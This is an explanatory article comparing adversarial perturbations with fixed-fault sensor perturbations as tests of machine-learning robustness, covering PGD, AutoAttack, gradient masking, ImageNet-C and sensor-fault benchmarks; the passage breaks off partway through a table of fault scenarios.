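# Adversarial Perturbations and Fixed-Fault Perturbations as Tests of Model Robustness

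## What are the two kinds of perturbation, and what makes a comparison fair?

A machine-learning model is robust when its output stays acceptably correct despite input changes that should not matter. Testers measure robustness by changing the input and recording how much the model's error grows. They find an adversarial perturbation by searching for the change that most increases a particular model's error. A fixed-fault perturbation instead copies a known equipment failure, such as a drifting sensor or a dropped signal, and does not depend on the model being tested. The two tests measure different things and can rank the same models differently.

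*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a wristband that estimates heart rate. The wristband's model receives a short window of recordings from six sensor channels, including blood volume pulse, skin conductance, temperature and acceleration, and returns one number in beats per minute. The paper uses this example to introduce MuViS-C, its benchmark of such estimators under sensor failure. A constant offset on the pulse channel causes substantial errors in the estimates of ModernTCN, a convolutional neural network, even when the other five channels are intact. The offset would be the same for any model that received the recordings.

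Someone who holds the network's weights could spoil the same window in another way. They could use the weights to compute whether raising or lowering each number in the window increases the error, then shift all the numbers slightly in the harmful direction. The altered signal might look like ordinary jitter, but the changes are specific to this network and would be different for another. *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021) describes an attack on a related estimator, which reads the pulse from video of a face. The attack pushes the predicted waveform towards a regular wave at a false frequency, which shifts the estimated heart rate towards that frequency.

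A model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. A loss $L(f(x),y)$ measures how far the output is from the correct answer $y$, for instance as the squared difference. A perturbation changes $x$ but not $y$, just as a faulty sensor reading doesn't change the wearer's heart rate. In SensorFault-Bench, a benchmark for models that forecast from sensor data, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*) corrupt only the history that the model sees and exclude any fault that would change the quantity to forecast ($y$), so a rise in error can come only from the corrupted input.

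### Robustness as a relation

To call a model robust, full stop, leaves most of the claim unstated. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation with four parts. There is a target $T$, the thing that must stay stable; a modifier $M$, the thing that changes; a domain $D$, the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance $\alpha$, the amount of movement in the target that one will accept. The target is robust to the modifier if

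$$d\big(T,\;T_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m\in D,$$

where $d$ measures distance between values of the target and $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$ by intervention, as in an experiment. For the wristband, the target could be the heart-rate estimate, the modifier the pulse channel, the domain all offsets up to three standard deviations of that channel, and the tolerance five beats per minute. Change any of the four and the claim changes with it. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a model supporting clinical decisions needs a much tighter tolerance than one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

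Most benchmarks measure whether a perturbation increases the error. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, instead measure whether the prediction changes at all, regardless of whether it is correct. The choice of target matters in their example of an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. Nobody may be able to say whether the rejection was correct, but the insurer would like to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision.

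An adversarial test and a fixed-fault test can share a target, a modifier and a tolerance, but they differ in the domain and in how the tester covers it. The definition requires the target to stay within tolerance for every change in the domain, so a single harmful change refutes the claim. In an adversarial test, the tester searches for such a change. Averaging over random faults cannot establish robustness to every change in the same way, because the average may be good even when a few faults cause severe failures. An averaged test fits the definition if the target is the model's average performance and the modifier is the distribution of its inputs. Freiesleben and Grote treat performance in deployment as the most important target, and on that reading a sensor fault is one intervention on the distribution.

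### The two quantities

The adversarial test aims at the expected loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ is the average over test examples and $\Delta$ is the allowed set, usually every $\delta$ whose size under some norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The fixed-fault test aims at the expected loss over draws from a failure process:

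$$R_{\text{fault}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[L\big(f(\tau(x;s,z)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The function $\tau$ is the fault, $s$ is its severity, and $z$ is whatever else is random about it, such as which channels fail. For sensor noise, $\tau$ adds a random number to each reading on the affected channels, and $s$ sets how large those numbers tend to be.

In $R_{\text{adv}}$, the model $f$ appears inside the maximum, so the worst $\delta$ depends on $f$, and different models are tested on different inputs. In $R_{\text{fault}}$, $f$ appears only in the loss, so a tester could generate and save every corrupted input before anyone had trained a model.

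If every draw of the fault fell inside $\Delta$, $R_{\text{fault}}(f)$ could never exceed $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. In practice the fault often lies far outside $\Delta$, and then neither quantity bounds the other. Brandt and colleagues, for example, apply offsets of up to three standard deviations, while the budgets they consider for adversarial training run from 0.05 to 0.3 on the same scale.

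Scher and Trügler draw the same contrast for classifiers, in terms of changed labels. They define the adversarial case by the nearest input that receives a different label, the $x_c$ that minimises $d(x_c,x)$ subject to $f(x_c)\neq f(x)$. For the other case they use a probability, $P\big(f(x+x')\neq f(x)\big)$, where $x'$ comes from a distribution that describes real measurement errors. In their experiments on small datasets, they draw 10,000 errors per test point and count how often the label changes. The distribution may vary from one input to the next, because a thermometer can be noisier at high temperatures and a percentage cannot exceed 100. A fixed fault may therefore depend on the input in any way, provided it does not depend on the model.

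### Where the line falls

Other possible criteria for separating adversarial from fixed-fault perturbations each fail on an ordinary case: size (adversarial perturbations would be the small ones), visibility (the ones nobody can see), realism (the ones that do not happen by themselves) and intent (the ones meant to do harm).

Random noise can be as faint as any attack, but it is still a fixed-fault perturbation if the tester draws it without using the model. The same kind of noise becomes adversarial, even though it looks no different, if the tester draws a thousand samples and keeps, for each model, the one that raises that model's loss the most.

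A physical sticker can be adversarial even if it is large and easy to see. Freiesleben and Grote describe adversarial changes as imperceptible, as does much of the literature, but their own first example is a coloured patch that disables a self-driving car's motion-sensing system when placed in a scene. The patch is visible, and anyone could print it. Scher and Trügler class such attacks, which the literature calls "real-world", as adversarial. A torn advertisement that the wind blows onto a road sign may cover as much of the picture, but it is not adversarial because no model was used to design it.

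Whether a perturbation is adversarial or fixed depends on whether it was chosen with a model in mind, not on whether anyone meant harm. If a saboteur cuts a sensor cable without knowing or caring which model will receive its data, the resulting flat reading is a fixed fault. When an engineer attacks her own model to improve it, the perturbations are adversarial despite her good intentions. Realism doesn't separate the two kinds either, since a fixed fault need not be typical. Windmann and colleagues, for example, call the upper severities of their faults stress-test settings and do not claim to have estimated them from field data.

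Freiesleben and Grote want developers to ask, among other questions, whether the environment adapts strategically to the model in ways that hurt its performance. The answer classifies all three cases correctly.

SensorFault-Bench draws the boundary in the same place. Under its Appendix B.1, a fault can be scored only if studies of sensor data or domain experts attest to it, it recurs in deployed systems, and it can alter the history that a forecaster receives. Scoring must also be possible without access to a model's internals or a simulator of the particular plant. Windmann and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks because an attacker shapes the input to work against a model's objective, whereas each scored fault follows a set mechanism of sensor failure. The rule about internals would not be enough to exclude all such attacks, since Freiesleben and Grote note that attacks can succeed even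 when the attacker can only send queries to the model. The exclusion applies only to scoring, and Windmann and colleagues do train some forecasters on adversarial perturbations before scoring them on the same eight faults as the rest.

### Two senses of a fair comparison

A comparison between models $f$ and $g$ can be fair in two senses. Both models can receive the same perturbed inputs, or each can face its own worst case under the same rules, with the same allowed set, the same budget and an equally thorough search. A fixed-fault test is fair in the first sense. An adversarial test cannot be, because $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ and $R_{\text{adv}}(g)$ come from different inputs by construction, and the models share $\Delta$ instead. A buyer choosing between the models wants the same-inputs comparison if they expect cables to fail, and the own-worst-case comparison if they expect an opponent, because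 the opponent will choose the input after seeing which model the buyer picked.

A benchmark can combine both kinds of perturbation. SensorFault-Bench applies the same eight kinds of fault to every model, but its headline score uses only the fault that raised each model's error most. On a dataset of electricity-transformer readings, a recurrent network (GRU) has a worst-scenario error of 0.707, from missing data, and a linear model (DLinear) has one of 0.548, from a stuck sensor. The score therefore compares each model on its own worst fault of the eight, and Windmann and colleagues state explicitly that it does not compare models under a common scenario. A buyer who knows that sensors in her plant tend to stick should compare the models' errors for that fault instead.

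Both senses depend on conditions that are easy to break.

**The test must not depend on one candidate.** If a tester optimises perturbations against $f$ and gives them to both models, the test depends on $f$ even though both models see the same data, because the data were built to defeat $f$. Dependence can also arise earlier, when designers choose datasets or severities after seeing which models do well on them. Brandt and colleagues instead set their maximum severity by the old convention that three standard deviations mark an anomaly. Windmann and colleagues chose their Beijing air-quality station and their wind turbine before training any models, based on the length of the usable record and closeness to neighbouring sites. In an own-worst-case comparison, the attack must suit each model equally well, which is harder to arrange.

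**In a fair comparison, no model has been trained or tuned on the faults used to test it.** SensorFault-Bench reserves seven families of fault for training, all different from the eight it scores, and selects models on clean data only. MuViS-C is less strict. Its ordinary models were tuned for clean accuracy, but Brandt and colleagues tuned their adversarially trained model partly on offsets, noise and a channel stuck at its mean, all of which belong to the fault types in the final test. They used only one channel and a few severities, and explain that tuning on clean data alone would have left the adversarial training with almost no effect. That model shows the smallest average degradation, 1.253 times its clean error, against 1.281 for XGBoost, a tree-based model that was not tuned on faults. The difference is small and not statistically significant, so the tuning could easily have contributed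 to the ranking.

**Measurement error must be equal across models.** A fixed-fault score is an average over random draws. It scatters around the true value, and more draws shrink the scatter. The error in an adversarial score has a direction. A search may miss the worst perturbation but can never find anything worse than the worst, so the measured loss falls short of $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ by some amount $h(f)\ge 0$. The measured difference between two models is then

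$$\hat R(f)-\hat R(g)=\big[R_{\text{adv}}(f)-R_{\text{adv}}(g)\big]-\big[h(f)-h(g)\big].$$

If the search falls equally short on both models, the second bracket is zero and the ranking does not change. If $f$ only makes the search harder, $h(f)$ is large and $f$ looks robust when it is not. Repeating the same weak search does not correct this error.

**A fair comparison reports clean error separately from the increase in error that the perturbation causes.** A model that starts with a lower error than another may still have the lower error after it has degraded badly. The heart-rate data in MuViS-C are an extreme example. The figures below are root-mean-square errors in beats per minute, and the error under faults is the average over all ten failure types, every channel and every severity.

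| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.41 | 5.27 | 2.19 |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.32 | 10.25 | 1.10 |

Of the nine models that Brandt and colleagues tested on these data, PatchTSMixer, a network that processes the signal in short patches, has the best ratio and ModernTCN has the worst. But ModernTCN has the lowest error under faults, so a buyer who wants the most accurate reading from a failing wristband should choose it. If she chose by ratio alone, she would get PatchTSMixer, which has nearly twice the error.

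## How is an adversarial test run, and what does its score mean?

The usual score from an adversarial test of a classifier is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy equals $1-R_{\text{adv}}(f)$. Testers can rarely compute it exactly for a large network, so they search for harmful perturbations and count the inputs on which the search succeeds. The measured score therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the model.

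### From threat model to score

The tester begins with the threat model, which defines what the attacker knows, may change and wants. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) gives a full threat model for attacks on systems that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and map how the land cover changed. The attacker knows the model, its preprocessing, the correct labels and the gradients, but cannot alter the weights, and wants to cause any error rather than a particular one. The attacker may change the earlier image, the later image or both. When the attacker changes both, each image has its own full budget for changes, which makes the attacker stronger than if the two images shared one budget.

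The next choices are the norm and the budget $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no number in the input may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\ell_1$ the sum of the absolute changes, and $\ell_0$ how many numbers change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The budget has to be small enough that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence whose designers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed. Earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit, so changing 55 may have changed the correct answer $y$ itself.

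The tester also needs a loss for the search to maximize. The common choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy rises smoothly as that probability falls. The number of errors can't guide the search in the same way, because a small change to the input usually leaves it unchanged.

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

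$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one slope for each number in the input. As in the wristband attack, every number moves in its harmful direction, here by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. One network in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of the inputs perturbed this way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, however, that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the strongest possible perturbation. The slopes are accurate only near $x$, so a full step of $\varepsilon$ may overshoot.

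Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the rule as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any number that has left the allowed set back to its edge. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses typical settings on small greyscale pictures of clothing: $\varepsilon=0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha=0.25\varepsilon=0.025$, and 20 steps from each of three random starting points. With those settings, one step on three invented pixels looks like this.

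| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Current value $x^t$ | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gradient | 2.1 | −0.3 | 0.04 |
| After the step of 0.025 | 0.615 | 0.125 | 1.015 |
| After the return to the allowed set | 0.600 | 0.125 | 1.000 |

Pixel 1 exceeds its limit of 0.50 + 0.10, so it goes back to 0.60. Pixel 2 stays inside its range and keeps its new value. Pixel 3 is within the budget but above 1, the value for white, so it drops to 1. The size of a gradient doesn't affect the step, so a gradient of 0.04 moves its pixel as far as one of 2.1. Over 20 steps a pixel can move a total of 0.5, five times the budget, which is enough to cross the allowed range and turn back.

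Finally, the tester counts the broken inputs. Durgule treats an input as broken if any of the three runs ends in an error. If a model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 test images before any attack, and the attack breaks another 370, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. For a model that returns a quantity, such as the heart-rate estimator in the wristband, outputs aren't simply right or wrong, so the tester reports the size of the error under attack instead.

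The possible searches depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients exactly. A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the output, either the score for each class or just the final label, and has to infer a harmful direction from how the output changes. A transfer attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also fools the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that even attacks that use only the label can match gradient attacks if they run long enough. They say the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed one is poor evidence of robustness. Yu and colleagues also found that transfer attacks between their six models were considerably weaker than direct white-box attacks.

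### Bounds from two sides

The search can miss a harmful perturbation, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, apart from sampling error from the finite test set.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given input. One way to get such a proof is to calculate a range that must contain every output the network could produce for any allowed perturbation, and to check that the correct class wins throughout the range. The calculated range is usually wider than the true one, so the proof can fail on an input that is in fact safe. The certified share is for that reason a lower bound:

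$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for one model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The model's designers had certified 93.32% of the test images, and Croce and Hein's attack left 93.96% correct. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,332 are therefore provably safe, 604 were either misclassified from the start or broken by the attack, and 64 remain undecided. The designers' own attack had left 96.38% correct, which is also a valid upper bound but leaves 306 images undecided.

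The other eight MNIST models in the same evaluation scored at most 92.83% under attack, which is an upper bound on their robust accuracy. The certified model's robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so it is the most robust of the nine on these images at this budget.

Tight bounds on both sides of a model's robust accuracy are rare. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. For a model without a certificate, the tester has only the upper bound from an attack, and a weak attack can put that bound almost anywhere between the true robust accuracy and the clean accuracy.

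### Defences that fell

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how far off that upper end could be. They tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven had appeared robust because earlier attacks could not use their gradients. New attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the one that partly held. (Some designers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.) The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and they kept 47% accuracy and, at a smaller budget, 15%.

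This failure is called gradient masking. PGD needs gradients that point towards higher loss over distances comparable to its steps. A model can lack such gradients and still have harmful perturbations all around its inputs. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and describe three ways it arises. Some defences clean the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, an attacker can run the cleaning as normal and leave it out when computing the gradient. Other defences randomise the input, which makes a single gradient mostly noise, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. Still others pass the input through a long optimisation loop, in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up, and the attacker uses a change of variables to avoid the loop.

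Two years later, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, one that their designers had built for that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen of them, from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and circumvented all thirteen. Four of the results on CIFAR-10, all under $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
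| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can switch a different set on. The loss stays flat, jumps, then stays flat again, and the slope on one plateau is useless for predicting the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the input, which smoothed out the jumps, and then ran an ordinary attack for 100 steps.

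The diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree in their secondary guesses, took less ingenuity to break. The original evaluation ran PGD for 10 steps of $\varepsilon/10$, so the attack could move at most $\varepsilon$ in total and had no steps to spare for correcting its direction. Later tests kept the model the same and changed only the attack. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the clean one, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

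The original results for the error-correcting codes already suggested that the attack had not worked properly. The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The attack failed because the implementation computed logarithms in a numerically unstable way.

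Mixup inference, which averages the model's answers over blends of the input with other images, still scored 43.9% under attack. But the underlying adversarially trained model scored 42.5% without it, so the claim that the defence added robustness failed.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack;
- a query-based or transfer attack beats a white-box one;
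- an attack with no limit on size still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget brings no more successes.

Any of these signs shows that the search is underperforming, but their absence is weaker evidence that it is working well. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had come to use the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of obfuscation.

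### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had published guidance on how to attack one's own defence, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow it could get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune attacks for each new defence, so they built AutoAttack to run without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy. The other aims at nine wrong classes in turn and uses a targeted form of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

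$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{u_{\text{rival}}-u_{\text{correct}}}{u_{\text{first}}-u_{\text{third}}}.$$

Each $u$ is the model's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability. The numerator is the difference between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but it pushes $p_y$ so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. The ratio stays the same because the factor cancels. One CIFAR-10 model with very large scores had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. It still classified 79.67% of images correctly when Auto-PGD used cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when Auto-PGD used the new loss.

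The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help, making up to 5,000 queries per image. Using several attacks matters because each one misses many adversarial examples on some model. One network still classified 89.48% of images correctly under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, but none under the version with the new loss.

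AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein still offer it as a minimum test. It reduced the robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.50%, while the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%, though the two teams may have attacked different trained copies. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, lists each defence's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

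### How reliable are the attacks now?

AutoAttack is still a common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it on 1,024 validation images per model. Recent work has also checked the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks. Each attack's optimality score measures how closely it matches the best result from any of the attacks across a range of budgets. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one software library and 26% with another. Differences like this often came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Naming only the attack and the budget therefore leaves out details that can decide the result.

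Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that AutoAttack does not show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They select groups of attacks that each look for the smallest harmful perturbation, and spend a fixed number of queries where it helps most. On 13 defences held out from the selection, their groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under the $\ell_2$ norm, on up to 13 under $\ell_1$ and on up to 10 under $\ell_\infty$. This tightens the upper bound but leaves a gap between it and the lower bound. Scionis and colleagues measure closeness to the best result in their own pool of attacks, and an attack from outside the pool could still do better.

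Tracking the loss at each step of an attack doesn't show whether a different attack would lower the model's score. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 images per model and found that the loss curves of adversarially trained models looked much alike even when their robust accuracies differed substantially. He also takes the loss levelling off before step 20 as a sign that the attack had nearly converged. That may be right for his small network, but Croce and Hein saw PGD level off below the loss that Auto-PGD reached, whatever fixed step size they chose.

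### Exposure without frequency

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one because the tester has the harmful input, and anyone with the model can check it. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's evaluation has an accuracy of 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Someone with its weights can therefore get a wrong answer on at least 56% of the test images without changing any colour value by more than 8/255. About 13 points of that 56% are images the model misclassifies without an attack, and the attack causes the other 43.

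The score does not measure how often inputs that cause errors would occur without an attacker. An image counts as broken whether a tenth of the allowed perturbations cause an error or only one in a trillion does. The score also covers only perturbations within the budget. A stuck pixel that reads white where the scene is black has changed by 1.0, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. The attack never tries that image, although it would look almost unchanged to a person, so the score does not indicate how the model will classify it.

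## How is a fixed-fault test run, and what does its score mean?

To run a fixed-fault test, a tester chooses failures that occur in real equipment, writes each one as a formula with an adjustable severity, applies the formulas to the test data and averages the model's error. The computation is easy because it involves no search. The hard part is deciding which failures to include, how severe to make them and how to combine the results into one score.

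### From catalogue to formula

Few recordings of real failures are available as test data. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues gave this as a reason to model sensor faults mathematically in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (2009), adding that it is just as hard to produce a particular fault on purpose. According to Brandt and colleagues, Balaban's group traced the physical failures of eight common sensor types to five kinds of behaviour: bias (a constant offset), drift, scaling (a wrong gain), noise and hard faults such as a stuck reading. The behaviour depends on how a sensor works, not where it is installed, so a list drawn up for aircraft is also useful in a chemical plant.

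In the same year, *Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, by Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, described sensor network faults with examples from real deployments. These faults include isolated outliers and sensors stuck at one value. Later benchmarks also cover saturation, where a sensor cannot report beyond some limit, as well as missing data and timing errors.

The formulas below come from MuViS-C, the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues that includes the heart-rate wristband. They apply to one channel of readings $x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}$, measured in units of that channel's standard deviation, with the channel's training-data average set to zero. The severity $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The five readings are invented, and the right-hand column shows them at $s=0.5$.

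| Fault | Formula | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x_t$ | 0.4, 1.0, 2.0, 1.2, −0.6 |
| Bias | $x_t+3s$ | 1.9, 2.5, 3.5, 2.7, 0.9 |
| Linear drift | $x_t+3s\,\frac{t}{T-1}$ | 0.40, 1.38, 2.75, 2.33, 0.90 |
| Gain error | $x_t(1+2s)$ | 0.8, 2.0, 4.0, 2.4, −1.2 |
| Saturation | $x_t$, limited to $\pm3(1-s)$ | 0.4, 1.0, 1.5, 1.2, −0.6 |

At the same severity, the bias moves all five readings by 1.5, while the saturation changes only one reading, by 0.5. Two faults of the same severity can therefore do different amounts of damage, even within one benchmark.

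Some faults change the timing of the readings more than their size. If a clock error stretches the same series by a factor of two, the model receives 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0. Every value looks plausible, but the peak arrives two steps late and the window no longer includes the fall after it.

Standardising the data lets a tester apply one formula to both thermometers and pressure gauges, but it can change which fault the formula represents. Suppose a skin-temperature sensor has an average reading of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. If its gain drops by half, it reads a true 34 °C as 17 °C, sixteen standard deviations below the average. Halving the standardised reading instead takes it from 1 to 0.5, which is 33.5 °C. This shrinks the signal towards its average, a much milder fault than a gain error in the raw reading.

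### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Both sensor benchmarks in this section take much of their method from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote 15 types of corruption:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
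- blur from poor focus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness;
- changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Some types imitate equipment failures, such as impulse noise, which represents bit errors. Fog obscures the scene instead, but neither kind of corruption depends on the model under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so each photograph has its own fog cloud. They also published the finished images, so every network can be tested on the same photographs with the same fog. They saved these images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds a little JPEG compression to each image's main corruption.

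Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up these errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad
\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would give fog more influence. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates puts the two on a similar scale. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, though Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any other baseline would do. ResNet-50, a later network, has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, which means that its error rates average about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of images.

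A network can lower this score just by being more accurate on clean images. To isolate the damage done by the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Suppose AlexNet's error rates at the five severities of a corruption are 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95%, and a newer network's are 34, 46, 58, 70 and 82%. The sums are 375 and 290, so the newer network's corruption error is 290/375, or 77%. Relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error at every severity. If clean error is 43.5% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network, the newer network's relative corruption error is $(290-120)/(375-217.5)$, or 108%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but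 on average it loses more accuracy to the corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. The mean corruption error weights all 15 types equally, so it doesn't estimate robustness as they define it. Someone who runs cameras on a foggy coast would have to give fog more weight.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so if they do. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for other types, so a network trained on the test corruptions may score well only because it learned those particular distortions. They provide four extra corruptions for validation and allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise.

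### SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues test forecasters on data from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and 862 road sensors. Each forecaster receives the last 96 hours of readings and predicts the next 6 or 96 hours. They include a fault only if there is evidence that it occurs in practice and they can reproduce it on recorded data, control it with a single severity setting and apply it with little computation.

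The replay rule excludes some serious failures. If a controller opens a valve in response to a false reading, the plant behaves differently afterwards, so the later recorded values are no longer the correct answer. Scoring that failure would require a simulator of the plant. Eight faults, which Windmann and colleagues call scenarios, meet all the criteria.

| Class | Scenario | Effect on an affected channel at severity 1 |
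|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Adds 0.75 to every reading |
| Value | Attenuation | Multiplies every reading by 0.25 |
| Value | Noise | Adds random numbers with standard deviation 1 |
| Value | Spike | Adds 7.5 to a single reading |
| Timing | TimeStretch | Replays half the window at a fifth of the speed |
| Timing | TimeCompress | Replays half the window at ten times the speed, repeating the last reading when the data run out |
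| Availability | StuckSensor | Holds the first reading for the rest of the window |
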